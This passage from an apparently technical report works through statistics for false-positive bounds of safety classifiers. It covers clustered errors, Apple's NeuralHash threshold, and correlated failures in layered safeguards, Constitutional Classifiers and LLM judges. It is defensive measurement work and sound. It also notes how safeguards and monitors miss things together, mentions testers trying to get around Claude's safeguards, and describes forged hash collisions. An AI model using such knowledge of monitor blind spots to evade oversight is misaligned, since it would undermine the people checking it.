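The results differ because each calculation assumes a different number of false flags per affected user, as the third column shows. A test of 3,000 users has a 5% chance of finding no false flags when such tests include three affected users on average. With three affected users, the false-positive rate is 1 in 100,000 if each has one false flag and 1 in 1,000 if each has 100.

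The two middle rows use the same ρ but disagree because ρ fixes the variance of the error count, not the chance of a count of zero. Under the beta-binomial model, affected users have an average of 7.4 false flags, but about 29% have only one and a few have dozens. If we pick a false flag at random and look up its user, we will probably find a heavily affected one, and the average for users found this way is 20.8, which is the design effect. Using the design effect in a formula for an error-free test amounts to assuming that every affected user has 20.8 false flags. This concentrates errors in fewer users than the beta-binomial model does, so an error-free test is more likely to happen by chance.

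Adding new users tightens the bound far more than collecting more conversations from the same users. Under the beta-binomial model, 100 conversations from one user are worth 13.5 independent conversations, and 1,000 are worth only 22.6. Under the design-effect calculation, a user's conversations are never worth more than 1/ρ, or five, independent ones. Collecting 300,000 conversations from 30,000 users, ten from each, instead of from 3,000 users, 100 from each, lowers the beta-binomial bound from 7.4 to 1.9 in 100,000.

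### Effective sample size in an exact formula

Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the exact binomial formula (the Clopper-Pearson bound). The formula assumes a whole number of independent trials, but an effective sample size isn't a count of trials and is usually not a whole number. The design effect corrects a variance, so using it in a binomial likelihood is at best a first approximation. In the reporting template, Kaur asks for the exact bound on the nominal counts alongside a bound from either a beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations, a regression method that allows for correlated outcomes.

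In the 3,000-user example, the design-effect calculation gives the more cautious of the two answers that use ρ. When errors are rare, clusters are equal in size and ρ is known, no pattern of errors gives a higher bound, because the average number of false flags per affected user can't exceed the average found by picking a false flag at random and counting how many false flags that user has. The design-effect bound still isn't an exact confidence bound, but an operator who doesn't trust the beta-binomial model could reasonably report it as a worst case for the stated ρ.

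Kaur's alternatives also have a weakness when a test has no errors. Generalized estimating equations can't produce a useful interval when every outcome is the same. The beta-binomial bound needs a value of ρ, which can't be estimated from a test without errors. The template allows an upper bound on ρ instead of an estimate. That is the only option here, so that upper bound has to come from outside the test.

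Survey statisticians routinely do what Kaur warns against. Edward Korn and Barry Graubard's method puts an effective sample size, adjusted for the number of clusters, into the Clopper-Pearson formula. *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, the documentation for the widely used SAS statistics package, lists the method among the standard options. The CDC uses it to judge which survey percentages are reliable enough to publish, and describes it as generally conservative and performing well near zero.

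Those surveys mostly estimate percentages from samples that contain some events. At zero events, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) then uses the actual sample size and flags the estimate for review by a statistician. In the 3,000-user example, that would mean treating all 300,000 conversations as independent, with the statistician's review as the only remaining protection against clustering. The standard is also designed for much coarser figures, since it treats an interval up to five percentage points wide as small.

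### Prompts and responses in the Claude 2 model card

Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a language model released in 2023. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, and on four of them the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal used for comparison. With prompts as the unit, the rate is 1.2% (4 out of 328), with an exact two-sided 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

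But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and scored all 1,640. The rate per response matters more for a claim about the deployed model, because responses are what users receive, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, there were between 4 and 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total, before allowing for sampling error. According to the card, the model failed in about half of its responses to one of the four prompts. Kaur reads this as a verbal description of intra-cluster correlation. If Anthropic had published the number of failures for each prompt, anyone could have calculated the rates per prompt and per response and estimated ρ.

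### Resampling whole clusters

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the error rate each time. In a cluster bootstrap, the analyst draws whole users. Some users appear two or three times in a resample and others not at all, but all 100 of a user's conversations are included each time that user is drawn, which preserves the correlation within users. After several thousand resamples, the 95th percentile of the recalculated rates is the upper bound. The method needs no estimate of ρ and no model of how error rates vary, so it is attractive when there are many errors.

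If the data contain no errors, every resample also has none, so the recalculated rate is always zero and the interval runs from zero to zero.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports such an interval for one retrained safety classifier. The reported false-positive rate on 2,000 harmless prompts is 0.0%, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0.0% to 0.0%. The rate is an average over three training runs, rounded to one decimal place, so there may have been an error or two. Even if all 2,000 prompts passed in every run, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound for independent prompts would be 0.15%, a rate that would produce about 15,000 false flags in ten million harmless conversations. The three runs scored the same prompts, so they don't provide 6,000 independent trials.

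The bootstrap's upper bound is still too low when only one user is affected. About 37% of the resamples will leave that user out, and the resample at the 95th percentile will include the user three times, so the upper bound is three times the observed rate. The exact bound for a single independent event is 4.7 times the observed rate. The bootstrap's reliability depends on the number of affected users rather than the number of false flags, so it remains poor even if one novelist has two hundred false flags.

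### Clustered standard errors in language-model evaluation

Language-model researchers have mostly borrowed another tool, from the social sciences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for benchmarks in which groups of questions share something, such as a passage of text to read. With $s_{i,c}$ for the score on question $i$ of cluster $c$, $\bar{s}$ for the average over all $n$ questions and $SE$ for the ordinary standard error, the formula is

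$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}$$

The added sum runs over pairs of questions in the same cluster. It is large when scores in a cluster deviate from the average in the same direction, and close to zero when they vary independently. The paper calls this a "sliding scale" between treating each question as an observation and treating each cluster as a single observation.

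*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break EU law, shows why the correction matters. Its 600 requests are variations on 60 originals. If all ten versions of a request always received the same score, the benchmark would contain only 60 independent observations, and its confidence intervals should be about three times as wide as the ordinary formula gives. The benchmark's results include both ordinary and corrected intervals, so readers can see how much clustering widens them.

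For rare errors, the formula has the same defect as the bootstrap. If every score is zero, every deviation from the average is zero, and so is the clustered standard error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally against using such intervals on small benchmarks. They simulated thousands of evaluations with a known true success rate and counted how often each kind of interval contained that rate. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. With clustered questions and small samples, both the ordinary and clustered intervals contained the true rate less often than their stated confidence level.

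A Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model avoids having to choose one value of ρ, which measures how much clusters differ. It starts from a uniform prior for the overall rate and another prior for ρ, then weights each combination of the two by how well it predicts the observed counts. Applied to the 3,000 clean users, with the priors that Bowyer and colleagues use, it gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 50 in 100,000. Most of that figure is due to the prior for ρ, which has a median of about 0.6. Error-free data don't lower the estimate of ρ, because a test with no errors is more likely if errors are concentrated in a few users. A team with good reason to think that ρ is near 0.2 would need to put this into the prior.

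Medical researchers face the same difficulty when each patient in a study of a diagnostic test contributes several readings. Short (2019), in *Confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for a single proportion*, discusses specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) and finds that existing clustered intervals still need better coverage in small samples. *Accurate Confidence Intervals for Proportion in Studies With Clustered Binary Outcome* (2020) reports similar trouble when the true proportion is close to zero or one. It suggests Buehler-type exact one-sided intervals, which are reliable but take a lot of computing.

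### What biometric testers do

Testers of face and voice recognition have worked with low error rates and repeated subjects for decades. They commonly use the "rule of 30", which George Doddington proposed for speaker recognition. Under this rule, testers need at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. The standard deviation of a count of 30 independent errors is about 18% of the count, and multiplying by 1.645 for 90% confidence gives 30%.

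At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, finding 30 errors takes three million harmless conversations. The 30-error rule also assumes that errors are independent. With 100 conversations per user and a within-user correlation of ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 20.8, so the same precision requires about 620 errors and 62 million conversations. The design effect is the right correction here because the rule concerns the variance of the error count.

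Errors cluster in a more complicated way in face matching, because each comparison involves two photographs and one person's unusual features can affect their comparisons with everybody else in the test. In the subsets bootstrap, a common method in the field, the analyst resamples people and includes all comparisons that involve each person drawn. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) prove in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* that this method understates the uncertainty about false matches because it resamples only one person in each pair. According to their formula, with many people and correlated comparisons, it captures only about a quarter of the true variance, so the intervals are about half as wide as they should be. In their simulations with 50 people and five images each, the method's intervals for false matches fell short of 95% coverage at every error rate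 they tried.

When a safety classifier scores one conversation at a time, each conversation can belong to two kinds of cluster at once, such as its user and its template. If users share templates, resampling users preserves the correlation within each user but misses the correlation between users of the same template, so the resulting interval is too narrow.

Fogliato and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval, an approximate interval for proportions that doesn't collapse at zero, with an effective sample size estimated from the data. For errors that involve one person at a time, they never let that size fall below the number of people. When there are no errors, the variance can't be estimated, so they use this minimum. In the 3,000-user example, it gives an upper bound of about 90 in 100,000, close to the result from counting each user once. The US health-statistics rule for zero events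 instead uses the full sample size of 300,000. For decisions as serious as closing accounts, using the number of people seems a much better default.

### Estimating ρ from few errors

We can use the conditional reading of ρ to estimate it. For each known false flag, we calculate the share of the same user's other harmless conversations that the classifier also flagged. When errors are rare and clusters are the same size, the average of these shares is an estimate of ρ.

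When only a few users have false flags, one of them can determine the estimated correlation between false flags within a user. For example, suppose a test covers many users with 100 conversations each, and all 38 false flags come from four users, who have 30, 6, 1 and 1. The estimated correlation is 0.24, but it would be 0.04 without the first user. A second test of the same size might well include no user like the first, or two, so a report should give the counts per user with any estimate.

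An operator can also estimate ρ at a lower threshold, where false flags are more common, and use that value for the top score band, but it is hard to predict whether the estimate will be too high or too low. Suppose the classifier's internal scores follow a normal distribution and the scores of two conversations by the same user have a correlation of 0.5. Then ρ for false flags is about 0.05 at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, but only 0.01 at 1 in 100,000, so an estimate from the lower threshold would be too high. Templates can make the estimate too low. The role-playing template from the previous section, which appears in one harmless conversation in 50,000, would cause about 2% of the false flags at a threshold of 0.5 and two thirds of those at 0.9998.

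When natural errors are scarce, testers can take one false flag, write harmless variants of the conversation by changing the names, setting or wording, and count how many the classifier also flags. This measures how far a mistake extends to similar text, but not how often real users write such text, so the result is better as a guide to plausible values of ρ than as an estimate.

If none of this produces a credible value, the remaining option is to show how the bound changes with that value. The results for the 3,000 clean users, per 100,000, are as follows.

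| ρ | Beta-binomial bound | Bound using the design effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

Under the beta-binomial model, even a correlation (ρ) of 0.05 nearly triples the bound calculated by assuming independent errors. This test could support a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 only if ρ were practically zero.

Changing the sample is often easier than estimating ρ. If the operator draws one conversation from each of 300,000 users, correlation within users no longer affects the test, and the bound that assumes independence is valid again, provided that nothing else links the users. However, this sample gives a light user the same weight as someone with 5,000 conversations, so it estimates the average rate per user rather than the rate across all traffic. To recover the traffic rate, the operator has to weight each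 conversation by its user's volume, and uneven weights reduce the effective sample size.

### When the clusters are unknown

Conversations are easy to group by user because each has an account number, but they have no such label for template, document type or shared joke. They can instead be grouped by text similarity, for example by removing near-duplicates and then clustering numerical representations of the rest. The number of groups depends on how similar two texts must be to count as related, and no setting is obviously correct. It makes sense to calculate the bound under several groupings, such as by user, language, template and week, and to report the highest along with the grouping that produced it.

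Reading the false flags is the best way to find out which grouping matters. Ten flags from ten users look independent by account, but reading them may show that all ten users pasted the same exam question. Pinterest investigates rule-breaking items that have many views and recur in consecutive daily samples. Its policy experts classify each as an ambiguity in the policy, a new kind of threat or a labeling error, and Dobi and colleagues note that stored intermediate data allow such cases to be traced without a special study. Investigating a safety classifier's false flags in the same way would group them by cause, and the number of causes is closer than the number of flags to the right count for a confidence bound.

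Causes missing from the sample are harder to deal with. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed estimates their total share of traffic from the causes that appear only once in the sample. If 2% of the sampled conversations use a template found nowhere else in the sample, then about 2% of the traffic uses templates that the sample doesn't contain. The test provides no direct evidence about the classifier's errors on that 2%, so a claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 depends on assuming that unseen templates behave like the ones in the sample.

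The estimate applies only to traffic like that in the sample. It doesn't cover a template that goes viral next month or the next version of the classifier. If all 300,000 conversations in the example come from one week and one software version, they form a single cluster for any cause that changes by week or version, and no correction based on users can account for that. To learn how much the false-positive rate varies between weeks or versions, the operator has to test several of each.

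## Multiplying error rates across matches and checks

Operators often defend a serious action by pointing out that it requires several matches on an account, or that a second system must flag the case too. If two checks are each wrong once in 1,000 harmless cases, both will be wrong on the same case once in a million only if their errors are independent. But a harmless case that one check wrongly flags is often the kind that another wrongly flags too.

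### The conditional error rate

For any two checks, the chance that both wrongly flag a harmless case is

$$P(\text{both err}) = P(\text{first errs}) \times P(\text{second errs} \mid \text{first has erred})$$

The last factor is the second check's conditional error rate, which is its false-positive rate on harmless cases that the first check wrongly flagged. People tend to substitute the second check's ordinary false-positive rate, which is an average over all harmless cases, nearly all of which the first check passes. The few that the first check wrongly flags are unusual, such as violent fiction or toxicology reports, and the second check may be prone to misclassifying them too.

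In the ten-million-conversation example, the top score band contains 100 false flags and 50 true ones. Suppose a second classifier checks these 150 conversations and confirms 45 of the true flags. Its false-positive rate on all harmless traffic is 1%. If its errors are independent of the first classifier's, one false flag remains and precision rises from 33% to 98%. If the second classifier repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 50 false flags remain and precision is 47%.

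The same relationship can be written with a correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply it to stacks of safeguards around a language model, but it holds for any two yes-or-no outcomes with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$:

$$P(\text{both err}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two checks are each wrong once in 1,000 harmless cases, a correlation of 0.1 between their errors raises the rate at which both are wrong from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000.

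However, the correlation can be small even when the second classifier repeats many of the first's mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that it can't reach 1 unless the two error rates are equal. In the example above, the first classifier's false-positive rate is 0.001% and the second's is 1%, so the correlation couldn't exceed 0.031 even if the second classifier repeated every one of the first's mistakes. When it repeats half of them, the correlation is only 0.016, while the conditional error rate is 50%, which is much easier to interpret.

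The second check's conditional error rate is also easy to measure. An operator can run the check on a random sample of flags that reviewers have already identified as false. If it clears all 60 flags in a sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on its conditional error rate is 4.9%. Multiplying that by a first-stage rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a combined rate of about 1 in 2 million. Supporting the same figure with a direct test would require some six million harmless cases and no errors. This method assumes that the first-stage rate is known and that the 60 flags come from different mistakes, since flags caused by a single template would test the second check on only one mistake.

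### Apple's threshold of 30 matches

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The plan used NeuralHash, a perceptual hash function, which converts an image into a short code designed to stay the same when someone resizes, crops or compresses the image. The phone would compare each photo's code with codes of known abuse images supplied by child-safety organizations, rather than score the photo for harm. Encryption would hide the results from Apple until an account had enough matches.

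Apple (2021) published the tests behind the plan in a security review. Matching 100 million photographs that were not abuse images against the database produced three false matches. A separate set of about 500,000 adult pornographic images produced none. Apple then assumed a much worse rate, one false match per million photos, and an iCloud library larger than any that existed. On those assumptions, it chose a threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

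With independent errors, the calculation is easy to reproduce. If a library contains $n$ photos and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the number of false matches approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = n/1{,}000{,}000$, so

$$P(\text{30 or more}) \approx \sum_{k=30}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

For a library of one million photos, $\lambda$ is 1 and the probability is about 1.4 in $10^{33}$. It stays below one in a trillion up to about 5.8 million photos. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a blog post on the design, notes that Apple's figures can be used to work out the library size it assumed. If Apple used this formula, that size was nearly six million photos. Apple therefore chose a very cautious threshold, except that itassumed false matches were independent.

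Photo libraries contain many near-duplicates because people take several shots of the same scene. A perceptual hash is designed to give such photos the same code, so if one falsely matches, the others may well match too. The table below assumes a library of one million photos, arranged in bursts whose members either all match or all fail to match. Each photo has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, so the library averages one false match in every row.

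| Photos per burst | Bursts that must match | Chance of 30 or more false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.4 in $10^{33}$ |
| 2 | 15 | 1.5 in $10^{17}$ |
| 3 | 10 | 3.4 in a trillion |
| 5 | 6 | 7.5 in 100 million |
| 10 | 3 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 30 | 1 | 3.3% |

Bursts of three are enough to exceed the one-in-a-trillion limit. The last row is extreme because no real library consists entirely of 30-shot bursts whose photos all err together. Near-duplicates also don't always share a code. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested NeuralHash on celebrity portraits and found that about two thirds of the expected matches between near-identical pictures were missing. They counted only exact matches, whereas Apple's design also allowed for close ones. An operator could remove most of the risk from bursts by counting near-duplicates as a single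 match.

That remedy doesn't help when some accounts contain more of the photos that the system gets wrong. Suppose one library in a billion holds a million photos of a kind that NeuralHash falsely matches 30 times in a million. That library has a 52% chance of reaching the threshold even if its errors are independent. Such libraries alone would raise the average risk per account to about 500 times Apple's limit, but they would barely change the average error rate per photo.

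### Criticisms of the calculation

Apple described its assumed error rate of one in a million as two orders of magnitude worse than the measured rate of three in 100 million, but it is 33 times worse. For photos like those tested, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 8 in 100 million, so the assumed rate is still 13 times the bound.

For the pornographic images, however, finding no errors in 500,000 gives an upper bound of 6 in a million, six times the rate that Apple presented as its worst case. At this upper bound, a library of a million such images would have a 2.6 in a trillion chance of reaching 30 false matches, even if errors were independent. The true rate could be much lower, but the test was too small to confirm the assumption for the legal images that a reviewer is most likely to mistake for abuse.

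Soon after Apple published the figures, Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* objected that Apple had not said what kinds of photos the 100 million were, and a hash function may produce more false matches for some kinds than for others. The number of false matches also depends on the size of the database, which was unknown. The post also considered 100 million photos a small sample, because WhatsApp users were sharing 4.5 billion a day in 2017.

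Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found such a difference between kinds of photos. They found 12 pairs of visibly different pictures with identical NeuralHash codes among 202,599 celebrity portraits, and none in an equally large collection of photos without people. Blurring increased the number of matches, and in the most heavily blurred set, 588 pictures shared a code with a different picture. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all of their results.

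Their percentages count a picture as a false positive if it shares a code with any other picture in the collection, so they grow with the collection and don't measure how often private photos would match an abuse database. Their estimate for 100 million unblurred portraits is 5.5%, but the collision rate per pair of different portraits is only about 6 in 10 billion. At that rate, a database containing 1,700 similar portraits would produce about one false match per million portraits checked. This suggests that false matches are concentrated in pictures of faces, which make up nearly all of some people's libraries. It doesn't refute Apple's measured average, because real abuse images differ from celebrity portraits and the researchers had no access to abuse material.

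The researchers acknowledge that a threshold of about 30 matches can greatly reduce false accusations "by requiring multiple independent matches", but their own results call that independence into question.

Matches are no longer independent when an attacker causes them deliberately. Educated Guesswork considered the threshold calculation fairly reasonable when nobody is trying to fool the system, but useless against someone who creates innocent-looking images with the same codes as known abuse images. If an attacker sent a victim thirty such images, all thirty matches would have the same cause.

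### The second hash and human review

Apple's design had two further checks after an account passed the threshold. Apple's servers would run a second perceptual hash on low-resolution versions of the matching images. If that hash confirmed the match, human reviewers would look at the images before Apple disabled the account or reported the user. According to Educated Guesswork, the original announcement did not include the second hash.

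Against forged images, the second hash could have a very low conditional error rate, because an attacker can't easily design an image to fool a function that runs only on Apple's servers. Educated Guesswork pointed out that the second hash would have to be secret as well as independent for this to work. Natural errors are harder to assess. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hash, and found that it too falsely matched some different faces but made no errors on the photos without people. Evidently, two hashes with different designs can both be prone to errors on the same kind of picture, even if they don't falsely match the same pairs.

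Human review is a better answer because Apple's reviewers would have judged whether an image showed child sexual abuse, not whether it matched the database. If a photo of a garden chair happened to match, they would have cleared it at once. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, an assessment that Apple published, Forsyth (2021) argued that review would keep harmless users from being exposed to law enforcement even after a false alert. He also relied on the threshold to make false alerts extremely rare, but did not discuss correlated errors.

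Forsyth's argument about review seems right for most accidental matches. It is weaker for legal pornography with young-looking adults or for family photos of undressed children, where a reviewer looking at a small, low-resolution image could make the same mistake as the software. The user also loses some privacy in review, since an employee has to see the matching images to reject them.

The plan never reached that stage. Apple delayed it in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had abandoned it (TidBITS, *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, 2023). In a letter to a child-safety group, Apple (2023) said its main reason was its users' security and privacy, and warned that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Apple also wrote that scanning systems are "not foolproof" and that other platforms had caught innocent people for sharing ordinary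 pictures of their babies.

Two abuse victims sued Apple for not scanning iCloud for child sexual abuse material, but a federal judge dismissed the case in July 2026. She found that federal law doesn't require Apple to look for it (The Straits Times, *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud*). A similar suit by West Virginia's attorney general continues (Maruf and Duffy, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*). NeuralHash is still installed on Apple devices, but Apple never used it to scan accounts, so the one-in-a-trillion figure is still only a calculation.

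### Two-stage classifiers and ensembles

Many safety systems combine classifiers to save money. In a two-stage classifier, or cascade, a cheap model screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a more expensive one. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they only lead to another check. The system's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the first stage passes on, multiplied by the share of those that the second stage flags.

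An ensemble combines the judgments of several classifiers on the same case. Requiring all of them to agree before the system acts reduces false flags but misses more cases, while letting any one of them trigger a block makes false flags accumulate. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards in which any one could trigger a block. From each safeguard's separate error rate, they would have predicted that the stack refused 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Separate rates can mislead because some safeguards alter the prompt or response that later ones examine.

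Safeguards that use different technology can still make the same errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured whether the safeguards failed to stop the same harmful requests. Among six of the seven safeguards, differences in how hard each request was to stop accounted for 71% of the association between their failures. Something similar probably happens with harmless cases, since a first-person murder scene is difficult for almost any classifier.

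Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activity while it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, a separate language model trained for the task. The system then adds the two scores, expressed as log-odds, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

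With this rule, the external classifier can't simply veto the probe, so a confident error by the probe can remain even when the classifier disagrees. If the probe gives a conversation log-odds of 8 and the classifier gives it −2, the combined value is 3.5. In probabilities, the classifier's score is 12% and the final score is 97%. The probe also affects the outcome twice, because it both selects the case and contributes to its final score.

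Cunningham and colleagues give evidence that the probe and the external classifier complement each other. They compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers tried to get around Claude's safeguards. The Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two classifiers order the cases, was lower between the probe and the external classifier than between two external classifiers. Pairing the probe with an external classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two external classifiers.

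This is good evidence about missed attacks, but it doesn't settle whether the two classifiers err together on harmless traffic. The exchanges were all attempts to obtain harmful information, so they provide little evidence about how the classifiers treat ordinary users' homework or fiction. There is also reason to expect some shared errors, because both classifiers learned from much the same set of exchanges, and the labels for training the probe came from another classifier of the same family. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. This suggests that the probe's false positives are concentrated in one subject, but it doesn't show how many of those requests the external classifier would also flag.

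Even on harmless traffic, a rank correlation over all scores would be a poor measure of agreement among the highest ones. Suppose two classifiers put ten million harmless conversations in unrelated orders, except for 100 conversations that use the same template, which both classifiers place at the top. The rank correlation is about 0.00003, yet the two classifiers share every false flag in the top score band. Conversely, two classifiers whose scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, as in the previous section, have a rank correlation of 0.48 but share only about 1% of their false flags at a rate of 1 in 100,000. One can avoid this problem by counting how many of the probe's false flags on harmless traffic the external classifier also flags at the threshold in use.

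### Errors shared by different language models

Operators can also ask a general-purpose language model, perhaps from another company, to confirm a classifier's flag. Several recent studies have measured how often different models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models tested on other questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for whether models shared a company or design.

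*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not conditional error rates. If the only possible answers are "harmful" and "harmless", two wrong models always give the same answer. To judge a confirming model, we need to know how often it is wrong when the first model is wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a closer measure, which is the number of shared wrong answers divided by the number of comparisons in which at least one model was wrong. This ranged from 2% to 47% across four pairs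 of models, so the choice of the second model can matter a great deal.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides the most relevant measurements. It tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, on judging which of two responses was better, a task with only one possible wrong answer. The models were right about 92% of the time on a general test set, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and two of them erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. At an error rate of 8%, when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. On a safety data set, where accuracy was 71%, the correlation was 0.60, which implies that another model was also wrong about 72% of the time.

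If a confirming model repeated 60% of the mistakes in the ten-million example, 60 of the 100 top-band false flags would survive the second check. Someone who multiplied by the model's ordinary error rate of 8% would expect eight.

Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues calculate an effective number of judges, using the same design-effect correction as for clustered conversations. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models (which anyone can download) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 when they judged whether one sentence followed from another. The nine were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, so their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. With independent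 errors, that figure would have been 99.99%. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item, explained only a small part of the gap.

Some of the apparent overlap in errors may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If 3% of the reference labels were wrong, accurate models would tend to be marked wrong together on those items, which would account for a large part of an 8% error rate. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among their ten smaller judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so mislabeled items would affect their results much less than those of the most accurate models.

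A low correlation doesn't make a model a good second check either. In the same study, the correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one was only 0.07. But the smaller models were wrong on 34% of all items. By the formula above, they would repeat about 43% of a leading model's errors, compared with about 50% for another leading model. They would catch slightly more mistakes, but they would also reject about a third of the correct decisions.

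None of these studies measured errors on harmless conversations that a classifier had scored above 0.99. The error rates they did measure are thousands of times higher than 1 in 100,000, and correlations can rise or fall as the threshold becomes stricter. An operator therefore can't assume that a figure of 60% or 72% applies, but assuming that another company's model errs independently would be even less safe. Before relying on that model, the operator should run it on the classifier's known false flags, without showing it the original score, and on some confirmed true flags to see how many it would wrongly reject.

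## Test-set results at strict thresholds

Most published results for safety classifiers come from test sets. Accuracy and similar metrics summarize performance on the whole set and show little about the cases the classifier scores highest. Some researchers therefore report recall at a fixed low false-positive rate. This is the share of harmful cases the classifier catches when it is allowed to flag at most, for example, 1% of harmless ones.

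### Ranking the harmless cases

To calculate this figure, a researcher scores every case and ranks the harmless ones from highest to lowest. If the test set has 1,000 harmless cases, a 1% limit allows ten false flags, so the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest harmless score. The result is the share of harmful cases that reach the threshold. With $\hat f(t)$ and $\hat r(t)$ for the false-positive rate and recall observed at threshold $t$, recall at a limit of $\alpha$ is

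$$R(\alpha) = \max_{t\,:\,\hat f(t)\le\alpha}\hat r(t)$$

Papers often label recall at a 1% false-positive rate "TPR@FPR=1%", where TPR (true positive rate) is another name for recall. This metric depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether a score of 0.99 means a 99% chance of harm. Unlike precision, it doesn't depend on the base rate.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) evaluated privacy attacks at low false-positive rates, as security researchers already did for detectors. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a model saw a particular record in training. One simple attack classifies a record as seen if the model's loss (a measure of its error) on that record is low. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and tested this attack on those pictures and 25,000 others.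 The attack was right about 60% of the time overall. But on the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which it was most confident the model had seen, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% its recall was zero. Its accuracy came from correctly identifying high-loss pictures as unseen.

Carlini and colleagues also describe two imaginary attacks with the same accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses randomly for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Only the first is a real threat to privacy. The area under the curve (AUC), another common summary, has the same weakness as accuracy. AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. It averages over all false-positive rates, including those above 50% that nobody would use. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting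 recall against the false-positive rate on logarithmic scales, which makes the low rates visible.

### Reasoning before judging

In the Apple study, Chegini and colleagues used this measure to test a version of Llama-3-8B that they had fine-tuned to reason in writing before judging a text. They tested it with the reasoning switched on and off. In both modes, the score came from the model's probabilities for "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word of its answer, rescaled to add up to 1. The figures below are averages over nine test sets.

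| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Recall at 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at 0.1% | 19.8% | 3.7% |

Someone who compared only accuracy would choose the version with reasoning, even though at a 1% false-positive rate it catches about a third as many harmful cases as the version without reasoning. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, reasoning cut recall at that rate from 63.0% to 27.3%. On HarmBench and XSTest, it cut recall to zero.

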